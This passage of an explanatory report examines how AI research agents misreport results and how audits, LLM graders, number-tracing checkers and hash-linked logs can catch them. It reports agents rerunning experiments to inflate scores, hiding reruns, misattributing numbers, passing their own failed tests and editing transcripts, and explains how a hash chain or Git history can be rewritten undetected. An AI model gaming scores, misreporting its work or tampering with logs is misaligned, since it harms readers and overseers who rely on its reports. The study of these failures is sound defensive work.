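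The answers to a published benchmark may be in a language model's training data, so Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule determines whether the row is labeled "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions, such as exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place, and an even number of squares. The AI system has to develop a program that learns from labeled examples and predicts the labels of new rows.

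Luo and colleagues controlled the data, so they knew how high a program could score without cheating. In one test they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, the data reserved for the final evaluation. A program that had worked out the hidden rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had learned from the test answers.

Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. In four runs, however, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset, and it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It did the same in a fifth run and finished just above the 80% ceiling. Agent Laboratory used a subset of the data in one run and invented its own data in another, where the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Agent Laboratory's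 papers on those two runs did not disclose the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too.

Testing a program on a small or artificial sample is fine, but a reader who sees "100% accuracy" will assume that it refers to the benchmark named in the paper. High scores are also not a reliable warning sign. The Agent Laboratory run with invented data scored 66%, which doesn't look suspicious and is below its ceiling of 70%. The evidence that this score came from the wrong data was in the run's records.

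Two other tests found arbitrary choices more often than self-serving ones. In the first, the systems had to pick four of 20 versions of the puzzle, which ranged from easy to hard and had random code names. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, even though the order changed with every run. Someone choosing at random would pick those four once in 4,845 tries on average. The AI Scientist v2 picked versions from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each version, and 18% of the time when it couldn't. It made these choices before running any experiments, so this was not post-hoc selection. Easy benchmarks can still make a method look better than it is, however.

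The second test offered two equally good measures of accuracy, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colors. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels so that one measure would be lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower one. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it substituted measures nobody had asked for.

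### Reversing the test scores

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, compare versions on the second (the validation set), and use the third (the test set) once, at the end. Choosing between versions by test score is a form of post-hoc selection. The winner will tend to be a version that got lucky, and its score will be too high.

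Both systems have an internal scoring step that compares candidate experiments and chooses which one to develop or report, and this step has access to the test results. To find out whether it used them, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in training had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. They ran the scoring step on each project ten times with the original scores and ten times with the reversed scores, for 200 trials per condition. A scoring step that did not use test results would have made the same choices in both conditions.

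| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

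The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in training when the scores were in their original order, but chose it 49% of the time when the order was reversed. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. The 200 trials were ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so they are less informative than trials on 200 separate projects would be, and Agent Laboratory's 10% could come from just two projects. The increase for The AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much.

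Reversing the scores also makes a program that learned little in training appear to excel on new data, which would lead a careful researcher to suspect a bug. So the test shows that both systems use test scores, but it doesn't show how often this changes the result of an ordinary project, where the same candidate may lead on all three scores.

The flaw is in the software, so anyone who reads the source code once will know that it could affect every paper the system writes. In principle, developers can fix it simply by hiding the test results until the system has made its choice. For existing papers, an auditor needs the log to see which other candidates the system considered, and can then estimate statistically how much selection inflated the winning score.

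### The audit

Luo and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. It looked for four flaws: poor choice of benchmark, data leakage (letting test data into training), misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They told the auditor which flaw to look for, listed signs of it, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict with evidence.

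The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Flawed projects caught, paper alone | Sound projects flagged, paper alone | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
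| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The logs helped most with data leakage, which makes sense because leakage happens in the code. A paper can describe a clean split between training and test data while the program mixes the two. For post-hoc selection, the logs more than doubled the share of flawed projects the auditor caught, but the auditor still missed a third of them and raised no fewer false alarms than without the logs.

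The auditor's instructions may partly explain those misses. The prompt for post-hoc selection, as printed in the appendix, ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received that wording, it may sometimes have checked for the wrong problem. Also, three of the four signs it was told to look for involve a high test score alongside poor training or validation scores. An agent that reports only the best of five good runs may show no such gap. Only the fourth sign, several runs in the log with just the best one reported, would then reveal the selection.

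Luo and colleagues report that accuracy improved significantly for each flaw, with p below 10⁻⁷, but this looks too strong for two of them. With 200 projects in each setting, the rise from 57.5% to 72.5% for benchmark choice gives a p-value of about 0.002, and the rise from 53.5% to 70% for post-hoc selection gives about 0.001. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for either rise. The published comparison also adds the logs and the code at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

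### How many flags would be right?

Half of the projects in each test had the flaw. The share could be much lower among real submissions, and then a larger proportion of the flags would be wrong.

Suppose one project in ten is flawed, and a journal runs the audit on 1,000 projects with full logs and code. At the average rates in the table, the auditor will flag 78 of the 100 flawed projects and 270 of the 900 sound ones. The share of flags that are right is

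78 / (78 + 270) ≈ 0.22.

An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore turn away more than three sound papers for each flawed one. Half the flags would be right only if the auditor flagged fewer than 9% of sound projects while still catching 78% of flawed ones.

The audit could still help editors decide where to look. If they closely read the 348 flagged projects, they could find 78 flawed ones, compared with about 35 in the same number chosen at random. About 3% of the 652 projects that pass are flawed, compared with 10% of all projects. The auditor must also support each verdict with evidence, such as lines of code or log entries, so a person may be able to dismiss a bad flag quickly. An audit of the paper alone offers almost none of these benefits, and about 10.5% of its flags would be right, hardly better than the 10% expected from flagging papers at random.

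These figures assume that the auditor checks for one flaw. A journal would presumably want to check for all four, and the false alarms would add up. If they occurred independently, a project with none of the flaws would pass all four checks with probability

0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 ≈ 0.23,

so 77% of sound projects would receive at least one flag. The true figure is probably lower, because a project that confuses the auditor on one check may well confuse it on another. But it can't be lower than 42%, the rate for the benchmark check alone.

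### Planted flaws and edited logs

Data leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted these flaws into existing projects for the audit. To create leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, then edited the logs to match.

This was a reasonable way to get enough examples, but it means the logs recorded the flaws truthfully. The audit measures how well a model can find a problem that is in the record, not how well it would do if the system had left out a run or rewritten an entry afterwards. The drug laboratory with an unlogged folder for "test" injections would have done well in such an audit. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

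They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper an AI system produces autonomously. The evidence supports this, provided someone can establish that the logs are complete.

The exact error rates are also out of date, because both systems are from early 2025 and much stronger models have since replaced the auditor. A current model would probably catch more, though current agents also run longer projects and may make subtler mistakes. The advantage of having logs should outlast the 74% figure, because even a perfect auditor cannot find a discarded run in a paper that gives no hint of it.

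*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation". The paper identifies three kinds of failure through a review that also had access to the project's artifacts. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 agents published 936 studies over 12 weeks. One participating laboratory set up a journal for the agents' work, and running the submitted code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text.

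### Rerunning until the score improves

Newer agents can also report selectively, and their transcripts sometimes contain the reason. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports results from InnovationEval, a test built by the research organization Epoch AI. The test asks an agent to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agent has never seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. They had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

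Neither agent came close. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the best results. Scores usually vary between runs of the same method, so this is much like retesting a drug until it passes. Repeating runs is good practice when a researcher reports the average and the spread, but these agents did it to raise the score.

Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all, so readers had little chance of noticing them. The transcripts show that both agents had recognized that rerunning would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training).

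If a human researcher had written that in an email, an investigator would treat it as good evidence that the researcher had acted knowingly. Owen and Bye think the behavior was probably reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing what the task was meant to reward. But they say it is unclear how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The evaluators could correct the score without settling this, because they could see the reruns and exclude the gains from them. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Its method also slowed training considerably, and at similar training times the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15%.

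The transcripts also showed where some of the ideas came from. Both write-ups overstated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had built on that work. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. An auditor who checked only the score would have missed this.

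All of this evidence comes from one task. Transcripts like these are also better at proving misconduct than at ruling it out. A written reason for rerunning an experiment is strong evidence against the agent. Without one, an auditor can still count the runs but has to guess why the agent repeated the experiment.

### Agents that gave up their better claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much more candid reporting. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have drifted from the kind a model normally handles. Claude had six days and $3,000 of model usage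 for each question, and an author of each original paper then graded its work.

Both graders rejected the agents' papers for reasons other than concealment. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model calls and all the code the agents saved, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, seven had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, and four had expected it to misreport or lie about an experiment's success.

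The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them. The agent studying personas compared its method with a rival that had the same amount of training, and the result overturned its main claim. In the other project, a second experiment briefly seemed to reverse a disappointing negative result, but the agent checked the statistics, found an error, and kept the negative result.

The projects' main agents delegated work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results in five cases. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work and caught the problem each time, so none of the five reached the final draft. That is encouraging, although the count would exclude any misreport that both the main agent and the human reviewers missed.

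One of the graders, David Africa, nevertheless wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". He also wrote that the five main traits in the personas study appeared hand-picked and that the choice of training data had little justification. An agent can make such choices openly and report every run that follows from them. An audit of the log for missing experiments would then find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows the subject would see that the experiments were badly chosen.

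The second paper had a similar problem. After a few signals inside the model failed to detect changes in the data, the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The other grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent had exaggerated a failure, which readers are less likely to look for than an exaggerated success. Kirgis and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking, because they reserved the term for papers that get a high score by making a marketable but unsupported claim. Some of their collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was a similar fault.

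The agents also overstated how favorably reviewers had judged their work. They sent drafts to several AI reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early versions, while the others were far more critical, but both agents cited the favorable verdict as important context in their final reports. When they responded to criticism, they often just added caveats. These caveats were honest, but Africa found the resulting paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

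Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. It registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, whereas in Epoch's test the same model had inflated its score and not reported the reruns. The different assignments may explain this. Epoch asked for a better score than a fixed baseline, which a lucky run can produce. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a reviewer, and repeating an experiment is less obviously helpful for that. Three projects are too few to establish this explanation, but they show that a model's honest report on one task is a poor reason to skip checking the log on the next.

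Their log review has no measured error rate, because they did not plant known flaws to see how many it would catch. They also warn that they may have more readily noticed failures that fit their expectations. They published the detailed logs for only one of the two projects, because the human paper behind the other was still confidential. In one run the agent saved an access token in its project files, so anyone who releases such a record should search it for passwords and keys first.

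## Tracing the numbers in 135 agent-written papers

An auditor who has an agent's files can look for the run that produced each number in its paper. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents write 15 papers each and published the whole working folder behind every paper, which makes this check possible for all 135.

### A rule the agents knew about

Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data. It had internet access, no time limit, and up to five further rounds to review and improve its work. The runs averaged about 14 hours.

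Among other rules of conduct, the instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry. For one plasma problem, the agent also had to write down its model, range of settings and tolerance before the validation runs, report every setting in that plan, and log any model it abandoned. This is roughly a preregistration plus a laboratory notebook, though both stay in the agent's own folder. The instructions disclosed every condition the grader would check.

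The grader, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with its folder on about 18 integrity criteria. It graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met if the paper satisfied it in at least three gradings. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass the integrity check.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents passed on none.

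Requiring a perfect score is strict. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria would pass on only about 40% of its papers (0.95¹⁸). But this doesn't explain why six agents had no passes, because they still had none when Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the criteria.

So telling the agents about the rule did not get them to follow it. It may have helped, but the benchmark can't show this because no agent worked without the rule. In 128 of the 135 submissions, files or records that the agents had to hand in with the paper were also missing or inadequate. These included plans written before the runs, logs for each random seed, and lists of abandoned attempts.

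### What the failed papers got wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some work. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the grader's verdicts one criterion at a time and found the same pattern. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether they matched the code and 38% of those on whether their numbers were traceable, but only about 1% of those on hard-coded results or borrowed code. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. The grader flagged selective reporting on just 5% of the relevant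 criteria, but it could easily miss an agent that chose the best of many runs and logged only that one.

Many of the agents checked their own work, but often badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, then left one size out of the script that launched the runs. It built its completeness check from the same script, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished and missed the four that were never launched. In another project, an agent wrote a test that required an error below 0.0001. The error was 0.00012 and the test printed "FAIL", but the agent concluded that its formula was validated. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking of this kind in 58 of the 64 runs they examined closely.

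### Where the unsupported numbers came from

When a number in a paper has no support, the agent may have made it up, or it may have taken a real number from the wrong experiment, metric or run (misattribution). Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to measure how common each was by labeling 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, along with the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

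The annotators set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and the annotators could not find the other six. Misattribution accounts for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%. Adjusting for how Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose the sample lowers this to 81%.

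The misattributed numbers included these:

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| The new method's error, 0.045 | The standard deviation from a different run |
| The new method's fidelity, 0.9992 | The fidelity of the baseline it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three random seeds | The result from one seed |
| An overhead multiplier for quantum gates, 1.57 | The time one step took, in seconds |
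| An encoder's result, 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators independently labeled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. However, both annotators were on the research team.

A bigger problem is that an invented number can match something by accident, because these folders contain so many values. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers, 87% of the altered values still matched something in the files. A made-up number would therefore usually turn up somewhere, and an annotator might label it as misattributed. The multiplier of 1.57 looks like such a case, since it is hard to see how an agent would confuse the cost of a quantum circuit with a timer reading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that few numbers matched unrelated lines like this, but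 they don't give a count.

The evidence is stronger where the number belongs to a closely related quantity, such as the baseline's fidelity. Misattribution is therefore probably common in these papers, but four in five may be an overestimate. The six missing numbers haven't been shown to be invented, either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

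The sample also leaves out whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices or years. This excludes claims such as "ten seeds" and "400 rounds of training", which were among the typical failures the grader found. We therefore can't use the split between misattributed and missing numbers to estimate how often agents invented work rather than results.

### A checker that reads the labels

Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number is nearly useless as a test here, because between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed. For example, the value 0.1000 appears 24 times in one agent's files, but none of those entries is the result that the paper describes.

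Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at what each stored value is called. It uses fixed rules and no language model, and works as follows:

1. It extracts each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding words. For a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the result files and logs for values that round to that number. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because repeating a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
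3. It scores each match by how many words the paper's text shares with the label on the stored value.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are copies of the number with the last digits shifted slightly up or down.
5. It certifies the number if the best match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

The score is

shared words / √(distinct words in the two texts combined × words around the number).

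Suppose eight relevant words surround a number in the paper, and a stored value has a four-word label. If the two texts share three words, they contain nine distinct words in total, and the score is 3/√72, or about 0.35. If they share only one word, they contain 11 distinct words, and the score is 1/√88, or about 0.11, which is just too low to count.

In one paper, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any of the decoys (0.8747, 0.8751 and so on), and the checker certified the number. For the reported encoder result of 0.1000, the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

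The next table shows how each part of the checker performed on the 211 hand-labeled results. The last column uses a separate set of numbers that were slightly altered to make them wrong.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Traceable, according to annotators | Share of altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87% |
| Label score only | 103 | 95 (92%) | 19% |
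| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 (87%) | 4% |
| Label score and decoy test | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1% |

The label score accounts for most of the reduction in misattribution. Adding the decoy test doesn't improve accuracy on the labeled numbers, and it makes the checker miss 17 traceable ones. But with the test, the checker rejects nearly all altered numbers, which would matter a great deal if an agent were inventing results.

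### What a missing certificate means

A certificate from the checker is good evidence that a number can be traced. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before they labeled any numbers, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to fit the labels.

But the checker certifies only about 23% of results, and a journal that treated the rest as false would usually be wrong. Annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. In a paper with 100 results, the checker would certify about 23, and roughly 44 to 55 of the other 77 would be traceable.

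The checker misses valid numbers for ordinary reasons. A sentence that reports several results contains many words irrelevant to each one, which lowers the score. In a dense grid of similar results, the decoys match as well as the real number. Sometimes a log line or a vaguely labeled entry scores higher than the correct source.

A language model makes the opposite mistake, accepting too many unsupported numbers. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two work well together. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable. An auditor could accept the numbers that pass both methods, use the model to sort the rest, and send the doubtful ones to a person.

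Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the papers, which contain 14,577 results.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
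| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

The two OpenAI agents are far ahead, but their lead may be partly due to clearer labels in their files, which make their work easier to audit but not more accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the checker works equally well for every agent, because it certified about half of the traceable numbers in the labeled sample both for Sol and for the others. However, they deliberately chose the sample so that about 40% of it was certified, which would tend to make these figures similar. And if the checker certified 63% of all Sol's results and was nearly always right, it must have certified more than half of Sol's traceable results, compared with an estimated rate of about a third across all agents.

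The figure for GPT-6 Astra also comes from only four papers, with 113 results in total. Claude Opus 5 reported more than 200 results per paper, so it had many more chances to make errors.

Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity criteria, but the checker could certify only 14% of its numbers, possibly because the grader had only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers were traceable. The grader therefore probably checked a few headline results, and an agent could do well by getting those results right and being careless with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider this a hypothesis because they have not labeled enough of this agent's numbers to test it.

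### Two judges, two pass rates

GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the agent with the best results, so it could have favored its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, compared with the official judge's six. It passed seven that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed.

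Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents second and the open-weight agents third, so favoritism by an OpenAI judge doesn't explain OpenAI's lead. Claude was more lenient than the OpenAI judge toward all three groups, and most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, which it failed on 8.1% of individual criteria, compared with 16.7% under the OpenAI judge. The extra leniency toward Anthropic's agents could be favoritism, but with 30 papers it could easily be due to chance.

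The judges agreed on 81% of the individual integrity criteria, but chance alone would produce about 70% agreement because both judges passed most criteria.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences of judgment rather than random variation, because each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again. But they had Claude regrade only four of the 30 papers. Lee and colleagues had the same two models grade 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of the papers, and Claude did so for 69%. So some of the disagreement may be noise, although noise alone would not obviously make Claude more lenient.

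Nobody knows which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to review some of the papers, and when the scientists named a major weakness that the criteria covered, the official judge agreed 83% of the time. But the scientists didn't review the logs, so their reviews can't show whether the judge was right about integrity. A pass rate such as 21 of 135 is best read as one judge's figure, while the ranking of the three groups is better supported.

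### Is misattribution error or falsification?

If an agent reports the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as its own method's, this could be falsification under the federal definition, because the paper misrepresents the research. It isn't fabrication, because a run did produce the number. It is misconduct only if the person responsible acted at least recklessly.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues divide fabrication from misattribution too neatly by treating the first as a matter of intent and the second as a matter of record-keeping. A researcher can deliberately put a flattering number in the wrong row, and an agent can report a number without a source because it forgot to save the file. The single seed reported as an average is especially ambiguous, because the paper and the result files would look the same whether the agent copied the wrong line or picked the best of three results and called it the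 mean.

An auditor could apply the Office of Research Integrity's check for honest error by counting how many of the misattributed numbers made the agent's method look better. If careless mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the method, 17 or more out of 20 independent mistakes would help it only about one time in 800. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors, but someone else could start from the labels they have released.

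Even if most of the errors flattered the results, that would not prove intent to deceive. An agent that double-checks disappointing numbers but accepts pleasing ones will also leave mostly flattering errors in its paper. Lenient self-checking was very common in these runs, so this explanation is quite plausible.

Lee and colleagues call the 114 failed papers "not honest", while Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare the wrong numbers to the mostly inadvertent errors psychologists make when reporting statistics. Neither description follows from the evidence, which shows that the papers misdescribe the work but not why. The reason makes little difference to a reader who relies on the fidelity of 0.9992.

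### Inserting numbers from the result files

The cause of the errors matters for preventing them. If agents mostly make copying mistakes, the natural remedy is to stop them from copying. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents store results under descriptive labels and insert them into the paper directly from the files. Instead of typing 0.8749, the agent would write a command that fetches the value stored as "half_chain_entropy_bits" and rounds it to four places. If the agent later reran the experiment, rebuilding the paper would update the number.

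Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they have not tested it. It should prevent typing errors and outdated numbers, but it would not stop an agent from fetching the baseline's fidelity and describing it as the new method's, because the command would still run without an error.

Some of the agents already used commands of this kind. One paper by Claude Opus 4.8 contained 355 of them, and the agent cited the lack of unfilled commands as evidence that the paper was correct. All 15 of that agent's papers failed the integrity check. They may have failed for other reasons, but automatic insertion was not enough for them to pass.

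The inserted number therefore needs to keep a link to its source, including the run, metric and file, so that a reader or program can check the sentence against it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record such links between claims and evidence as a standard part of their logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say the proposal includes a design for a checker that nobody has built. Meta's reporting agent already keeps similar links for its tables and figures.

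Many researchers use experiment trackers, which record the settings, code version and results of each run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a tracker doesn't force anyone to compare its records with the agent's account. Any discrepancy comes to light only when an auditor looks. A journal could instead run the comparison automatically on every submission and ask authors to explain each number that doesn't match the records.

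A deceptive agent could defeat both the insertion commands and the checker, because both rely on result files that the agent writes. If it saved an invented value under a descriptive label, the command would insert the value and the checker would probably accept it. To catch this, an auditor would need a record of the run that the agent could not have written or edited.

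## Signed and hash-linked records of experiment runs

People and agents can both edit files on a computer they control. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an investigation that found agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models. Cryptographic tools can't prevent such tampering, but they can expose it if an outside party holds a small piece of the evidence.

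### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same code, and any change gives a different one. *Chapter 8. Secrets Revealed*, part of an online guide to the version-control program Git, gives the example of a file that contains only the word "sweet". Git always gives this file a code beginning aa823728, whatever its name. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find different contents that give the same code. An outsider can hold the code without seeing the file.

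In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an agent trains a model three times and logs the accuracy each time, the second entry includes the hash of the first, and the third includes the hash of the second.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | This entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1, accuracy 71% | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Run 2, accuracy 64% | 3f9a | b207 |
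| 3 | Run 3, accuracy 78% | b207 | 51ce |

The agent's operator later changes the 64% in entry 2 to 79%. The hash of entry 2 is now e81d, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b207, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would break the chain at the same place.

However, the operator can repair the break by writing e81d into entry 3. This changes entry 3's own hash from 51ce to 0c46, but no entry follows it, so nothing else needs to change. A program could make the same repair throughout a much longer log. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so only someone who kept a copy of 51ce can detect the change.

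*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) points out that a hash chain is tamper-evident only if there is a trusted copy of its last hash, and lists three ways to get one. A time-stamping service can sign a statement that the hash existed at a certain time. The owner can publish the hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Or an organization can keep copies on several machines, using a protocol that still works if a few of them are faulty or compromised. The trusted copy can be tiny because one hash protects every entry up to that point.

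A hash-linked log is weakest at its end. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the final entry, which had no later entry to check it against.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature is of little use if the operator holds the private key, because the operator can edit the log, rebuild the chain and sign it again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that combines signatures, time stamps and an append-only log, and acknowledges that whoever holds its signing key could sign a false record that no later check would detect.

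Even an honest outsider's signature covers only the record the outsider received. Brömme notes that anchoring a record's hash externally shows the record existed in a particular form by a particular time. It does not show that the record is true or complete, or who wrote it.

### Git as an audit trail

Many researchers already keep a hash chain, because Git builds one automatically. Each saved state, or commit, has a hash that depends on the files, the message and the hashes of the commits before it. According to thoughtram's *the anatomy of a git commit* (2014), adding a single space to one file changes the commit's hash.

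Git also provides tools for rewriting this history. *Chapter 5. Lessons of History*, from the same guide as the "sweet" example, explains how to go back to an old commit, change it, and have Git replay the later ones on top. The Arch Linux manual page *git-filter-branch* describes a command that can remove a file from every past version while preserving the original commit times. These tools have legitimate uses, such as removing an accidentally saved password. But a researcher could also use them to remove nineteen failed runs and leave the dates on the remaining commits looking unchanged.

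Git's documentation advises people to treat their work as final once they have pushed it, which means uploading it to a shared server. But a repository's owner can often overwrite the uploaded copy too, so an outside host adds real protection only if it blocks overwriting or keeps its own record of what it received and when. A time-stamping service needs only the hash of the latest commit. The researcher sends the hash and gets back a signed, dated receipt, which a journal can later compare with the repository.

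Like a registry's date stamp, the receipt can't rule out earlier trial runs. It also can't rule out a second repository with a different plan and its own receipt.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent uses Git as its audit trail. It commits its plans before the experiments that use them and logs every call to an outside model, with the request, response and cost. It also keeps a list of file hashes and a program that regenerates the reported numbers without using AI. This gives a reviewer an unusually thorough record, but the agent keeps it in its own directory, so the record is append-only by convention unless someone outside also holds the hashes.

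### How K-Veritas signs an experiment

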